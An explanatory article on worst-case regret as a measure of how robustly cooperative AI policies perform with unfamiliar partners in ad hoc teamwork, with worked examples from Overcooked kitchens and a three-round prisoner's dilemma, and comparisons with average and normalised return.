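# Worst-case regret as a measure of how robustly AI policies cooperate with unfamiliar partners

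## Testing a cooperative policy with partners it has never met

Worst-case regret is a score for how robustly an AI system cooperates with unfamiliar partners. It is the largest gap, over a set of test partners, between the system's result and the best possible result with the same partner. The score is used in ad hoc teamwork, the study of cooperation between agents that have never practised together. *JaxAHT* (2026), which describes a software library for the field, gives the example of robots from different manufacturers sharing a warehouse. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, mention a surgical robot that has to work with surgeons whose habits and expertise differ. In both cases the developer controls one member of the team and has to guess how the others will behave.

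The tests evaluate a policy, a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, based on what it has observed so far. In most of the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network starts by acting more or less at random in a simulated task. One complete run of the task is called an episode. During an episode, the simulator gives rewards, numbers that mark success, and their total is the return. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable. Training often continues for tens of millions of steps.

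When two agents share a task, which actions work well for one depends on what the other does. Training therefore fits a policy to the partners it trains with, and behavior that worked well with them can work badly with a new partner.

### The kitchen game

Much of the evidence on how policies cooperate with unfamiliar partners comes from simplified versions of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built one for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, in which two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Both cooks receive a reward of 20 for each soup served. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A later version, Collaborative Cooking, uses tomatoes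 and shows each cook only the nearby part of the kitchen.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which later papers reuse under slightly different names. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate side, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup. In Coordination Ring, both cooks must travel around a loop without blocking each other. Forced Coordination splits the equipment between two sides so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle, and the cooks do best by passing onions across it, though either can walk around it.

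Two cooks can organise the work in several equally good ways, and a team that trains together will settle on one of them. This arrangement is a convention, which works only if both partners follow it. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents who meet face to face and can pass each other on either side if they choose compatible sides. A policy trained only with copies of itself has no incentive to learn other conventions.

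Carroll and colleagues saw this in their kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, the policies trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot. People used both, so the policy would wait for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the policies usually moved in one fixed direction for a given part of the job, and kept bumping into people coming the other way until the person gave way.

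Carroll and colleagues paired the policies with a stand-in for a human, a network that imitates recorded human play. Policies that scored very well when paired with themselves did much worse with the stand-in. Part of the drop occurred because the stand-in is a weaker player. But a policy that had trained with the stand-in scored much higher with it, so the partner's weakness cannot explain the whole loss. A study with 60 human players showed the same pattern less strongly. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the policies' habits, which the stand-in could not do.

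Self-play had done well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the player. When the players are cooperating, such a mistake can hurt them both. In an example game from Carroll and colleagues, an agent aims for a reward of 8, but its partner takes the wrong branch and both end up with 1.

Clashing conventions may cause fewer of the failures in the kitchen than it first seemed. An unfamiliar partner also leads the policy into situations that never came up in training, where a network can behave badly even when no convention is involved. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding to training the kinds of situation that such a partner might create. They concluded that unfamiliar situations account for most of the failures in the original kitchens, and built a new version of the game in which covering those situations in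 training is not enough. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) provides similar evidence, since a single policy trained across a huge variety of kitchens cooperated better with new partners than policies trained with varied partners instead.

Training on extra kitchens did not eliminate conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared policies trained this way and found that they still favoured different actions in the same spot in Counter Circuit. Varying both kitchens and partners gave better results on 100 new kitchens than varying kitchens alone.

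Scores with familiar teammates can mislead because they don't show how well a policy will do with new ones. In Cramped Room, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) found that the training algorithm MAPPO led when its policies played with their original team but fell behind a rival, Disco103, when both played with new teammates. Some tasks show no such drop. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained simulated drivers in five independent runs, and drivers from different runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run.

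### What counts as ad hoc teamwork

In 2010, Peter Stone and three co-authors posed the formal challenge of building an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define the problem by three assumptions in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, and explain them using the example of a casual football match between strangers.

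1. **No prior coordination.** The players cannot practise together or hand out roles before kick-off. General knowledge is allowed: a player may assume that a fast teammate will make a good striker.
2. **No control over teammates.** A player can influence what the others do by playing well or badly, but cannot rewrite how they decide. Teammates may learn during the match, in their own way.
3. **Largely shared goals.** Everyone wants the team to win. Some may have a further incentive, such as a bonus for scoring, so long as it does not conflict with winning.

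Many of the kitchen papers use the name zero-shot coordination instead. Mirsky and colleagues treat that as the special case in which all teammates receive the same reward.

Villin and colleagues use the room that the word "largely" leaves in the third assumption. They trained their partner policies on rewards that weigh a cook's own deliveries against those of the whole team, with a different weighting for each partner. At the selfish end of their range, a partner still made soup, but its training reward went down slightly whenever the other cook delivered one.

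### The test

Villin and colleagues take their test procedure from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues modelled these tests on image recognition, where researchers score a system on pictures kept out of its training (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). In Melting Pot, researchers score a policy on how it does with partners kept out of its training.

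In the training phase, the developer has unlimited access to the game and may alter the rewards or show the policy extra information, but never sees the test partners. In the test phase, the policy gets no further training, so its rule for choosing actions stays fixed. It can still respond to a partner within an episode, because its actions depend on everything it has observed so far. For example, a policy with a memory can detect that its partner goes clockwise and do the same.

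Each test situation, or scenario, consists of the game, a set of fixed partner policies, and the number of places filled by copies of the tested policy (also called the focal policy or the ego agent). Leibo and colleagues use the example of a company that makes self-driving cars to explain why the number of copies should vary. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the same policy has to cope with both. In the self-play scenario, copies fill every place. Leibo and colleagues include it to check what would happen "if everyone behaved like that".

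A two-player kitchen with ten partner policies has eleven possible scenarios, because the tested policy can play with any of the ten or with itself. Games with more players allow many more scenarios. For example, one Melting Pot kitchen has nine cooks, and a test there can place one unfamiliar policy among eight copies of the tested policy.

The score in a scenario is the return per copy, which some papers call utility. If the tested policy π fills *c* places in scenario σ, and G₁ to G_c are the total rewards that its copies collect over an episode, then

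U(π, σ) = expected value of (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_c) / c

The expectation covers chance in the game and in the players' choices. The score does not include the partners' rewards. This makes no difference in the kitchen, where both cooks receive the same 20 for each soup, but it matters a good deal in other games, such as the three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma on which Villin and colleagues also test policies. In each round, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, while each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A policy that always defects earns a return of 15 with a partner that always cooperates, and the score does not reflect the partner's total of 0. In the self-play scenario, the same policy earns only 3, compared with 12 for a policy that always cooperates. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording the partners' returns as a secondary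 measure when harm to them is a concern.

The partners in the kitchen scenarios of *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) include a skilled chef, an apprentice (the same chef policy at an earlier point in its training) and, in most of the two-player kitchens, a partner that never moves. In the Cramped kitchen, the motionless partner also blocks one of the dispensers, so the tested policy has to find another and do all the work alone. The policies that Agapiou and colleagues trained scored close to random play in the kitchens, in large part because their training left out the small extra rewards for steps such as filling a pot that other kitchen studies rely on. The return measures the team's result regardless of who cooks, and with the skilled chef, a policy that pressed buttons at random beat every trained one because it mostly stayed out of the chef's way, while the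 trained policies interfered.

Villin and colleagues ran these scenarios in two kitchens, Cramped and Circuit, and added scenarios of their own. They used the same method with different random starting points to produce two groups of ten partner policies, then trained with one group and held back the other for the test.

### How the tested policies learn

The methods that recur in these comparisons differ mainly in whom the policy meets during training.

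- **Self-play:** the policy plays only with copies of itself.
- **Fictitious play:** the policy plays with earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from the whole of its training so far.
- **Best response to a fixed population:** the policy plays with a ready-made set of partners, meeting each scenario equally often, and training maximises its mean return over them.
- **Fictitious co-play:** the developer first trains many separate self-play policies, saves each one at several stages of skill, and then trains a new policy as a best response to the whole frozen collection.

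Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play, which trains a policy with 32 self-play partners, each saved at the beginning, middle and end of its own training. Separate training runs produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier saves add less skilled ones.

### From a table to a single number

Such a test produces a table with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario or group of scenarios. The table below rearranges results from Strouse and colleagues, who compared fictitious co-play with three variants of it. Each figure is the average number of soups delivered per episode across the five kitchens.

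| Tested policy | With an imitator of human play | With varied self-play partners | With untrained partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious co-play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Same, plus varied network designs among training partners | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Varied network designs, fully trained partners only | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

Practice with unskilled partners made the largest difference. Without it, deliveries fell from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner and by more than half with the partner that imitated human play.

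The four policies in this table come in the same order in every column, so any reasonable summary would rank them alike. Often, though, one policy does better than another with some partners and worse with others. Suppose policy A delivers 14 soups with an expert and none with a beginner, while policy B delivers 6 with each. The average, which *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes as the usual summary in the field, puts A ahead by 7 to 6. The lowest score puts B ahead by 6 to 0. Which policy is the better partner therefore depends on how each row is turned into one number. Regret compares each score with what the best possible teammate could have delivered with the same partner, which neither the average nor the lowest score takes into account.

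## How worst-case regret is calculated

*JaxAHT* argues against comparing raw returns across partners of different skill, since a low return can come from a poor policy or a weak partner. For example, a policy that helps to deliver two soups in an episode may have played badly, or it may have played as well as anyone could with a partner who kept getting in the way. Comparing its return to the best return achievable with that partner distinguishes the two cases.

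### The three quantities

The best achievable return in a scenario σ is

U*(σ) = max over all policies π of U(π, σ)

The maximum is over every possible rule for choosing actions, including rules that use memory or chance, while the partners' policies stay fixed. Fixed partners are in effect part of the environment, so "best" has a definite meaning here. A policy that reaches U*(σ) is a best response in that scenario.

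The regret of a policy π in a scenario is the gap between the best achievable return and its own:

R(π, σ) = U*(σ) − U(π, σ)

Regret is never negative, because no policy can beat the maximum. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over a set of scenarios Σ:

R_max(π, Σ) = max over σ in Σ of R(π, σ)

Villin and colleagues define all three this way for ad hoc teamwork. They adapted the idea from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), which studies a single agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. Villin and colleagues treat each scenario as one such environment.

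Regret compares the tested policy with a best response designed for each scenario's partner from the first step. The tested policy is the same in every scenario and has to identify its partner during the episode, so some regret comes from not knowing the partner in advance, and more skill would not remove it. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe U* as the return of an oracle that knows the environment. They note that this standard may be too strong, and also define a milder regret relative to an oracle that knows only how probable each environment is. Worst-case regret in ad hoc teamwork uses the stronger oracle.

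Self-play needs some care because changing the policy also changes its partner. In a small task from *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025), two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they grab different ones. Two specialists, one for each object, would succeed every time. Two copies of one policy cannot, because they have no way to decide which copy takes which object. If the policy takes the first object with probability p, the copies succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If success is worth 1, U* for self-play is therefore 0.5, rather than the 1 that two specialists could get.

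### The procedure

1. Fix the set of scenarios. Adding a scenario can raise worst-case regret but never lower it, so figures from different sets of scenarios are not directly comparable.
2. Find the best achievable return in each scenario.
3. Run the tested policy in each scenario for enough episodes to get a reliable mean return.
4. Subtract the tested policy's return from the best achievable return, scenario by scenario.
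5. Take the largest difference and record which scenario produced it.

Step 2 is the hard one. In a very small game, researchers can check every policy. In the kitchen game, a cook has six possible actions at each step, so ten steps allow more than 60 million sequences of actions. Researchers therefore estimate U* by training a policy for that scenario alone. A few partners are simple enough for a programmer to write the best response directly, as *JaxAHT* does for some partners in a food-gathering game.

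The subtraction has to be done for each partner before taking the maximum. Subtracting the policy's lowest return from the highest U* in the set would compare its return with one partner to the U* for another.

### A prisoner's dilemma worked by hand

The three-round prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work through by hand. In each round, both players choose at the same time. Each scores 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

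There are five scenarios. In four of them the tested policy meets a fixed partner:

- a partner that always cooperates;
- a partner that always defects;
- tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move;
- a tit-for-tat that opens with defection and then does the same.

In the fifth scenario, self-play, the policy is paired with a copy of itself. Villin and colleagues used the same four partners and five others in their experiment on this game.

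The two unconditional partners never react to what the policy does, so the best return with each comes from taking the higher payoff every round. With the partner that always cooperates, defecting earns 5 a round instead of 4, for a total of 15. With the partner that always defects, defecting earns 1 a round instead of 0, for a total of 3.

Tit-for-tat does react, so defecting in one round lowers the payoff available in the next. Its moves involve no chance, so checking the eight possible sequences of three moves is enough. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

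| Tested player's moves | Tit-for-tat's moves | Rewards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C C C | C C C | 4 + 4 + 4 | 12 |
| C C D | C C C | 4 + 4 + 5 | 13 |
| C D C | C C D | 4 + 5 + 0 | 9 |
| C D D | C C D | 4 + 5 + 1 | 10 |
| D C C | C D C | 5 + 0 + 4 | 9 |
| D C D | C D C | 5 + 0 + 5 | 10 |
| D D C | C D D | 5 + 1 + 0 | 6 |
| D D D | C D D | 5 + 1 + 1 | 7 |

The best sequence, which gives 13, is to cooperate twice and then defect in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond.

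The tit-for-tat that opens with defection plays the same way from the second round onwards. In the first round, a cooperator earns 0 against it instead of 4, and a defector earns 1 instead of 5, so every total in the table drops by 4. The same sequence is still the best, and it now earns 9.

In self-play, two copies that always cooperate get 4 each per round, or 12 each in total. No policy can score higher, because the score is the mean over both copies, and a round in which only one copy defects has a mean of 2.5.

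With these five numbers, we can score any policy. The next table gives the return of three simple policies in each scenario, with the regret in brackets.

| Partner | Best achievable return | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 15 | 12 (3) | 15 (0) | 12 (3) |
| Always defects | 3 | 0 (3) | 3 (0) | 2 (1) |
| Tit-for-tat | 13 | 12 (1) | 7 (6) | 12 (1) |
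| Tit-for-tat opening with defection | 9 | 8 (1) | 3 (6) | 5 (4) |
| Copy of itself | 12 | 12 (0) | 3 (9) | 12 (0) |
| **Average return** | | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| **Worst-case return** | | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Worst-case regret** | | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The least obvious entry is the 5 that tit-for-tat scores with the version that opens with defection. Each player repeats the other's last move, so in every round one cooperates and the other defects. Tit-for-tat scores 0 in the first and third rounds, when it cooperates, and 5 in the second, when it defects.

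Worst-case return favours the policy that always defects, since its return never falls below 3, but worst-case regret ranks it last. Two copies of this policy earn 3 each, whereas a policy that cooperates with its copy would earn 12, so its regret is 9.

The subtraction removes losses that no policy could have avoided, as the rows for the two tit-for-tats show. The policy that always cooperates scores 12 with one and 8 with the other, but its regret is 1 with both. The 4-point difference comes from the partner's opening move, which no policy could have prevented. The 1 point of regret comes from cooperating in the last round, when defecting would have scored more.

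Always cooperating has the lowest worst-case regret of the three, at 3, and reaches that value in two scenarios for different reasons. It loses a point in every round to the partner that always defects. With the partner that always cooperates, it misses a point in every round because it does not exploit the partner, although the best response would leave that partner with nothing. Regret does not account for this effect on the partner because it is calculated from the return, which leaves out the partner's rewards.

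No policy can get below 3 in these scenarios without using chance:

- Defecting in the first round limits the total with tit-for-tat to 10, a regret of 3. The policy must therefore open with cooperation.
- If the partner also cooperated, defecting in the second round again limits the total with tit-for-tat to 10. The policy must cooperate a second time.
- After two rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner could be one that always cooperates or a copy of the policy itself, and the policy has no way to tell them apart. Cooperating in the last round costs 3 over the game with the first, and defecting costs 3 with the second.

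A policy that randomises can do better. Suppose it cooperates twice and then defects with probability ¾. Its expected return is 12.75 with the partner that always cooperates, 0.75 with the one that always defects and 9.75 with a copy of itself. Its regret is 2.25 with each of these partners and 0.25 with both tit-for-tats, so its worst-case regret is 2.25.

### A table on which the measures disagree

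Of the three simple policies in the prisoner's dilemma, the one with the lowest worst-case regret also has the highest average return, but not the highest worst-case return. In other cases, a different policy can be best on each of the three measures. As an invented example, suppose that policies X, Y and Z each play with three partners. The best achievable return is 100 with partners 1 and 2, but only 20 with partner 3, who is much less capable.

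| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable return | 100 | 100 | 20 | | | |
| X | 100 | 50 | 12 | **54** | 12 | 50 |
| Y | 75 | 75 | 5 | 51.7 | 5 | **25** |
| Z | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33.3 | **20** | 60 |

X has the highest average return, because its perfect result with partner 1 makes up for losing half of what was possible with partner 2. Z has the highest worst-case return. Every policy has its lowest return with partner 3, so this measure depends only on that column, where Z achieves the best possible return. The 60 points Z loses with each of the other two partners don't affect it. Y has the lowest worst-case regret, because it never falls more than 25 points short of the best possible return.

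Regret ranks the policies differently from average return here only because worst-case regret takes the maximum. Averaging the regrets instead gives 19.3 for X, 21.7 for Y and 40 for Z, which ranks the policies in the same order as their average returns. Wang and colleagues explain in *ROTATE* that the best achievable return does not depend on the tested policy, so subtracting it shifts every policy's average by the same amount. The policy with the highest average return therefore always has the lowest average regret.

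The subtraction does matter for the worst case. If partner 3 earned an extra 80 points for the team in every episode, whatever the tested policy did, the best achievable return with partner 3 would rise to 100, and the three policies would get 92, 85 and 100. All the regrets would stay the same, so Y would still have the lowest worst-case regret. The worst-case returns would become 50, 75 and 40, so the policy with the highest worst-case return would change from Z to Y, even though none of the policies had changed its behavior.

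### How to read the number

Worst-case regret has the same units as the return. In the kitchen, where each soup is worth 20 to each cook, a worst-case regret of 60 means that with some partner, the policy's team delivers an average of three fewer soups per episode than it could have. For comparison, a policy that acts at random had a worst-case regret of 445, or about 22 soups, with the held-out partners of Villin and colleagues.

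Worst-case regret depends on how many points a policy loses, not on what share of the possible score it loses. Y gets only a quarter of the possible score with partner 3, but it loses 15 points there, compared with 25 with each of the others. Regret also depends on how the game awards points. If a soup were worth 10 points instead of 20, every regret would halve, so it makes little sense to compare worst-case regrets from games with different rewards.

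A worst-case regret of zero means that the policy matches the best response in every scenario, which is often impossible. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the lowest possible worst-case regret is above zero whenever two environments have no optimal policy in common. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best response to a partner that always defects starts by defecting, while the best response to tit-for-tat starts by cooperating. A player has to make its first move before seeing how its partner plays, so no policy can be the best response to both.

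In the task with two objects, suppose that one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. A policy that takes the first object with probability p has a regret of p with the first partner and 1 − p with the second. The larger of these is smallest when p is one half, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.5. Comparing this policy's regret with zero would wrongly suggest that the policy could be improved.

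A policy can have zero regret in a single scenario and still earn little. The policy that always defects has zero regret with a partner that always defects, although it earns only 3. If a partner blocked the serving hatch for the whole episode, every policy would deliver nothing and so have zero regret.

Worst-case regret is also an upper limit on a policy's average regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a policy's highest expected regret over any mix of environments equals its highest regret in a single environment. Y will therefore lose at most 25 points per episode on average, however often it meets each of the three partners. X loses less than Y on average when all three partners are equally common, but its average loss approaches 50 points as partner 2 becomes more common.

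### Reporting the scenario behind the maximum

A policy's worst-case regret does not show which partner produced it. The 9 for always defecting comes from self-play. Its highest regret with any of the four other partners is 6, which is the relevant figure for a developer who will only ever deploy one copy.

The scenario can also affect how a result should be interpreted. When Villin and colleagues tested their policies with partners less and less like the ones used in training, one policy's worst-case regret stayed at exactly 9. Its worst scenario was always self-play, which involves no unfamiliar partner, so the value could have risen only if some other partner had produced a regret above 9. The constant value is therefore not strong evidence that the policy copes with unfamiliar partners.

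Outside ad hoc teamwork, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used regret mainly to locate failures. They examined TiZero, a policy for simulated eleven-a-side football that had trained for 45 days. They divided the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position and searched each cell for starting positions from which another policy would have done better than TiZero against the same opponent. The comparison policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. None of these plays perfectly, so the measured gaps are lower bounds on the true regret.

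The search showed that TiZero was ineffective near the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. Someone trying to fix the policy would learn much more from these weaknesses than from the largest regret value from the football matches.

### Regret in online learning

Readers who know "regret" from machine learning may have a different quantity in mind. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed choosing the action whose largest shortfall across all possible states of the world is smallest. Worst-case regret in ad hoc teamwork follows this original version closely, with scenarios in place of states. Savage disliked the name "regret", partly because it suggests that the decision-maker finds out what the loss was. Users of a deployed policy usually don't find out, because nobody sees what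 a best response would have achieved.

In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to a sequence of games, and online learning grew out of this version. A learner makes a choice in each of T rounds, suffers a loss, receives some feedback and then chooses again. If xₜ is its choice in round t and ℓₜ(x) is the loss that a choice x would have brought in that round, its regret is

Regret_T = [ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − min over x of [ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_T(x)]

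The second term is the total loss from repeating the single choice that turns out, in hindsight, to be best. Orabona illustrates this with a game of guessing numbers between 0 and 1, in which the loss is the squared error. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has a total regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, whatever the numbers are. For 1,000 rounds, that is less than 32, or about 0.03 per round. The learner succeeds if its regret per round shrinks towards zero over time.

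The ad hoc teamwork test takes place after training has ended, so the policy does not learn from one episode to the next. Running more episodes makes the regret estimate more precise but does not add to the regret itself.

The two quantities also use different baselines. The online-learning baseline changes the learner's choices but keeps the sequence of losses fixed, whereas U* accounts for how the partner would have responded to different behavior. For example, over three rounds against a policy that always defects, tit-for-tat plays C, D, D. With those moves held fixed, defecting every time is the best single choice and earns 7, so the policy's online regret is 0. Its regret in the scenario is 6, because tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating with a more cooperative player. A policy that always cooperates has an online regret of 3, because defecting against three cooperative moves would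 have earned 15 instead of 12, but its regret in the scenario is only 1.

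## The case for average return, raw or normalised

A developer who knows how often each partner will turn up can work out what a policy will earn in use, and the answer is an average. If β(σ) is the probability of meeting scenario σ, the expected return per episode is

U(π, β) = sum over all σ of β(σ) × U(π, σ)

Suppose a warehouse's records show partner 1 on 60% of shifts and partners 2 and 3 on 20% each. The invented policies X, Y and Z would then average 72.4, 61 and 36 points per episode. X still loses half of the possible points with partner 2, but its average already includes that loss, weighted by how often partner 2 appears. A developer who chose Y for its lower worst-case regret would give up more than 11 points per episode to protect against a mix of partners that the records don't show.

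An average also weights each failure by how often it occurs. If a policy scores 50 points below the best achievable return with a partner it meets once in a thousand episodes, that shortfall lowers its average by 0.05 points per episode, but its worst-case regret is at least 50 however rarely that partner appears. This argument assumes that good episodes can make up for bad ones, as they can when the points come from delivering soup.

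### What researchers maximise and report

Average return is the field's formal objective. *ROTATE* defines the aim of ad hoc teamwork as the highest expected return with partners drawn from the evaluation distribution. *JaxAHT* gives the same objective and, "per common practice", makes every partner equally likely, so the expected return becomes a plain mean across partners. *ZSC-Eval* also assumes equal probabilities.

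Recent papers mostly report mean returns. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired policies that see only part of their surroundings with 12 held-out partners, and reported the mean return with its standard error. Their method scored 249.0 ± 12.2 on a layout called Open, where the closest rival scored 165.5 ± 10.6. On another layout, FC, the scores were 25.4 ± 8.9 and 24.0 ± 4.3, and the standard errors let readers see that this lead may be noise.

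*PopGen* (2026) also averages the team's reward across partners, and it counts the partners with which each method did best. The leading method did best with 14 of 16 partners, and a rival did best with the other two. The count helps show whether a high average comes from only a few partners, but it does not measure the size of each lead.

### Why an average is easier to estimate

Averaging across scenarios partly cancels the errors in the separate estimates. If the estimates for 12 partners are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of their mean is about 3.5 times smaller than that of a single estimate. A worst-case measure takes its value from one partner's estimate, so it doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

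In a food-gathering game in *ROTATE*, average return clearly separates the paper's method, also called ROTATE, from its closest rival, CoMeDi, but the lowest score with any partner does not. Wang and colleagues used six training runs for each method and tested each policy for 64 episodes with each of 9 to 13 partners. They calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the training runs at random many times, separately for each partner, recalculating the score each time and keeping the middle 95% of the results. ROTATE collected 89.5% of the food on average (interval 88.9 to 90.1) and CoMeDi 85.8% (85.1 to 86.6). The lowest share of the best achievable return that each got with any partner was 0.79 (0.71 to 0.87) for ROTATE and 0.78 (0.73 to 0.83) for CoMeDi.

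In all six tasks, the method with the highest mean return also had the highest worst-case share, so the choice between these two summaries did not affect which method came first. The choice mattered more below first place. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi's mean return of 111.6 was close to ROTATE's 115.5, but its worst-case share was 0.28, compared with 0.42 for ROTATE.

One odd partner also has limited influence on an average. Suppose a programming error gives one of 12 partners a habit that no real teammate would have, and the tested policy loses 120 points with that partner. The average return falls by 10 points, but worst-case regret is at least 120.

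### Why subtracting U* leaves the average ranking unchanged

Averaging the regrets of X, Y and Z ranked them in the same order as averaging their returns. The same holds for any policies and any partner distribution β, as writing out the mean regret shows:

sum of β(σ) × [U*(σ) − U(π, σ)] = sum of β(σ) × U*(σ) − sum of β(σ) × U(π, σ)

The first sum on the right is the same for every tested policy, and the second is the average return, so mean regret is a constant minus average return.

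A developer who compares policies by their averages can thus skip estimating U*, and an error in U* could not change the ranking. Training that maximises mean return already minimises mean regret. The case for worst-case regret has to rest on taking the maximum. U* then no longer adds the same constant to every policy's score, because each score uses the U* of that policy's own worst partner.

The result also depends on using the same benchmark for every tested policy. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap whose benchmark varies by policy, because it subtracts a policy's return with separately trained partners from its return with copies of itself. In a game where four agents must reach four different goals, plain self-play scored 990.0 with copies and 77.4 with separately trained partners, a gap of 912.6.

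A gap that large is a useful warning, but ranking methods by their gaps can mislead. Of two other methods, E3T scored slightly higher than MEP with separately trained partners (130.8 compared with 127.6), but it had the larger gap (859.2 compared with 832.4) because it also did better with copies of itself.

### Normalised return

Dividing by the best achievable return has a different effect from subtracting. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues propose a measure called Best Response Proximity, or BR-Prox:

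BR-Prox(π) = aggregate over σ of U(π, σ) / U*(σ)

The aggregate can be a mean, a median or another summary, and U* is estimated from a policy trained for that partner. They give two reasons for dividing by U*. A mean return provides no standard for judging how well cooperation carries over to new partners, whereas a ratio of 0.8 means the policy achieved 80% of what was possible. Partners also differ in ability, and the capable ones dominate a raw mean because more points are available with them.

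| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Mean ratio | Lowest ratio | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.70** | **0.50** | 50 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | **25** |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 |

X has the highest mean ratio and the highest minimum ratio, while Y still has the lowest worst-case regret. Z also overtakes Y on mean ratio, although its average return was lower (33.3 compared with 51.7). The order changes because dividing by U* changes how much each partner counts. A point earned with partner 3, where only 20 are available, counts five times as much as a point earned with either of the others.

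This reweighting can reveal failures that raw returns hide. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues split their kitchen partners into a more skilled and a less skilled half and found that current methods had lower ratios with the skilled half. Raw returns could easily show the opposite pattern. For example, a policy that earns 60 of a possible 100 with an expert and 18 of a possible 20 with a beginner has a higher return with the expert, but achieves only 60% of the possible return there, compared with 90% with the beginner.

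Readers can also interpret a ratio without knowing a game's reward scale. In the same paper's simulated football exercise, self-play scores 0.20, and five methods that train with a population of partners score between 0.75 and 0.81. The intervals of those five overlap, so the test shows that they beat self-play but not which of them is best.

The paper aggregates scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If 12 partners each supplied one score, this mean would exclude the three worst, so a policy that failed completely with those three could match one that did not. The paper also recommends publishing 95% confidence intervals and the range of the middle half of the scores, since one number cannot show how results vary between partners, but that range also leaves out the three worst partners.

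*JaxAHT* adopts the ratio as best practice but takes a plain mean over partners, so the worst partners count, and reports 95% bootstrap intervals. Its estimates of U* were sometimes too low, which inflates the ratios. For partners that imitate human players, *ROTATE* replaces U* in the denominator with the return that two copies of the imitator achieve together. A better teammate could exceed that return, so a ratio of 0.8 does not mean 80% of the best achievable return.

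### Difference or ratio

A difference is suitable when a point of reward is worth the same with every partner. If the points are parcels loaded in a warehouse, the 50 that X loses with partner 2 matter more than the 15 that Y loses with partner 3.

A ratio suits cases where each partner has a separate claim to good help. Suppose each point is a daily task that a care robot helps someone complete, and partner 3 can complete at most 20 because of limited mobility. With Y, that person completes 5. Losing 15 of 20 tasks may matter as much to them as losing 75 of 100 would to someone more mobile, but the regret is only a fifth as large in the first case.

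Outside ad hoc teamwork, researchers have chosen between regret and ratios on similar grounds. *A Minimax-MDP Framework with Future-imposed Conditions for Learning-augmented Problems* (2025) suggests that a ratio may make comparisons more meaningful when demand for a product varies widely. *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information* (2019) uses regret because the ratio in its problem is always unbounded.

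Ratios have a similar weakness in cooperative games when U* is close to zero. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating scores 12 of a possible 15 points with the partner that always cooperates, a ratio of 0.8. With the partner that always defects, it scores 0 of a possible 3, so the ratio is 0 even though the loss is again 3 points. With a partner who blocks the serving hatch for the whole episode, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

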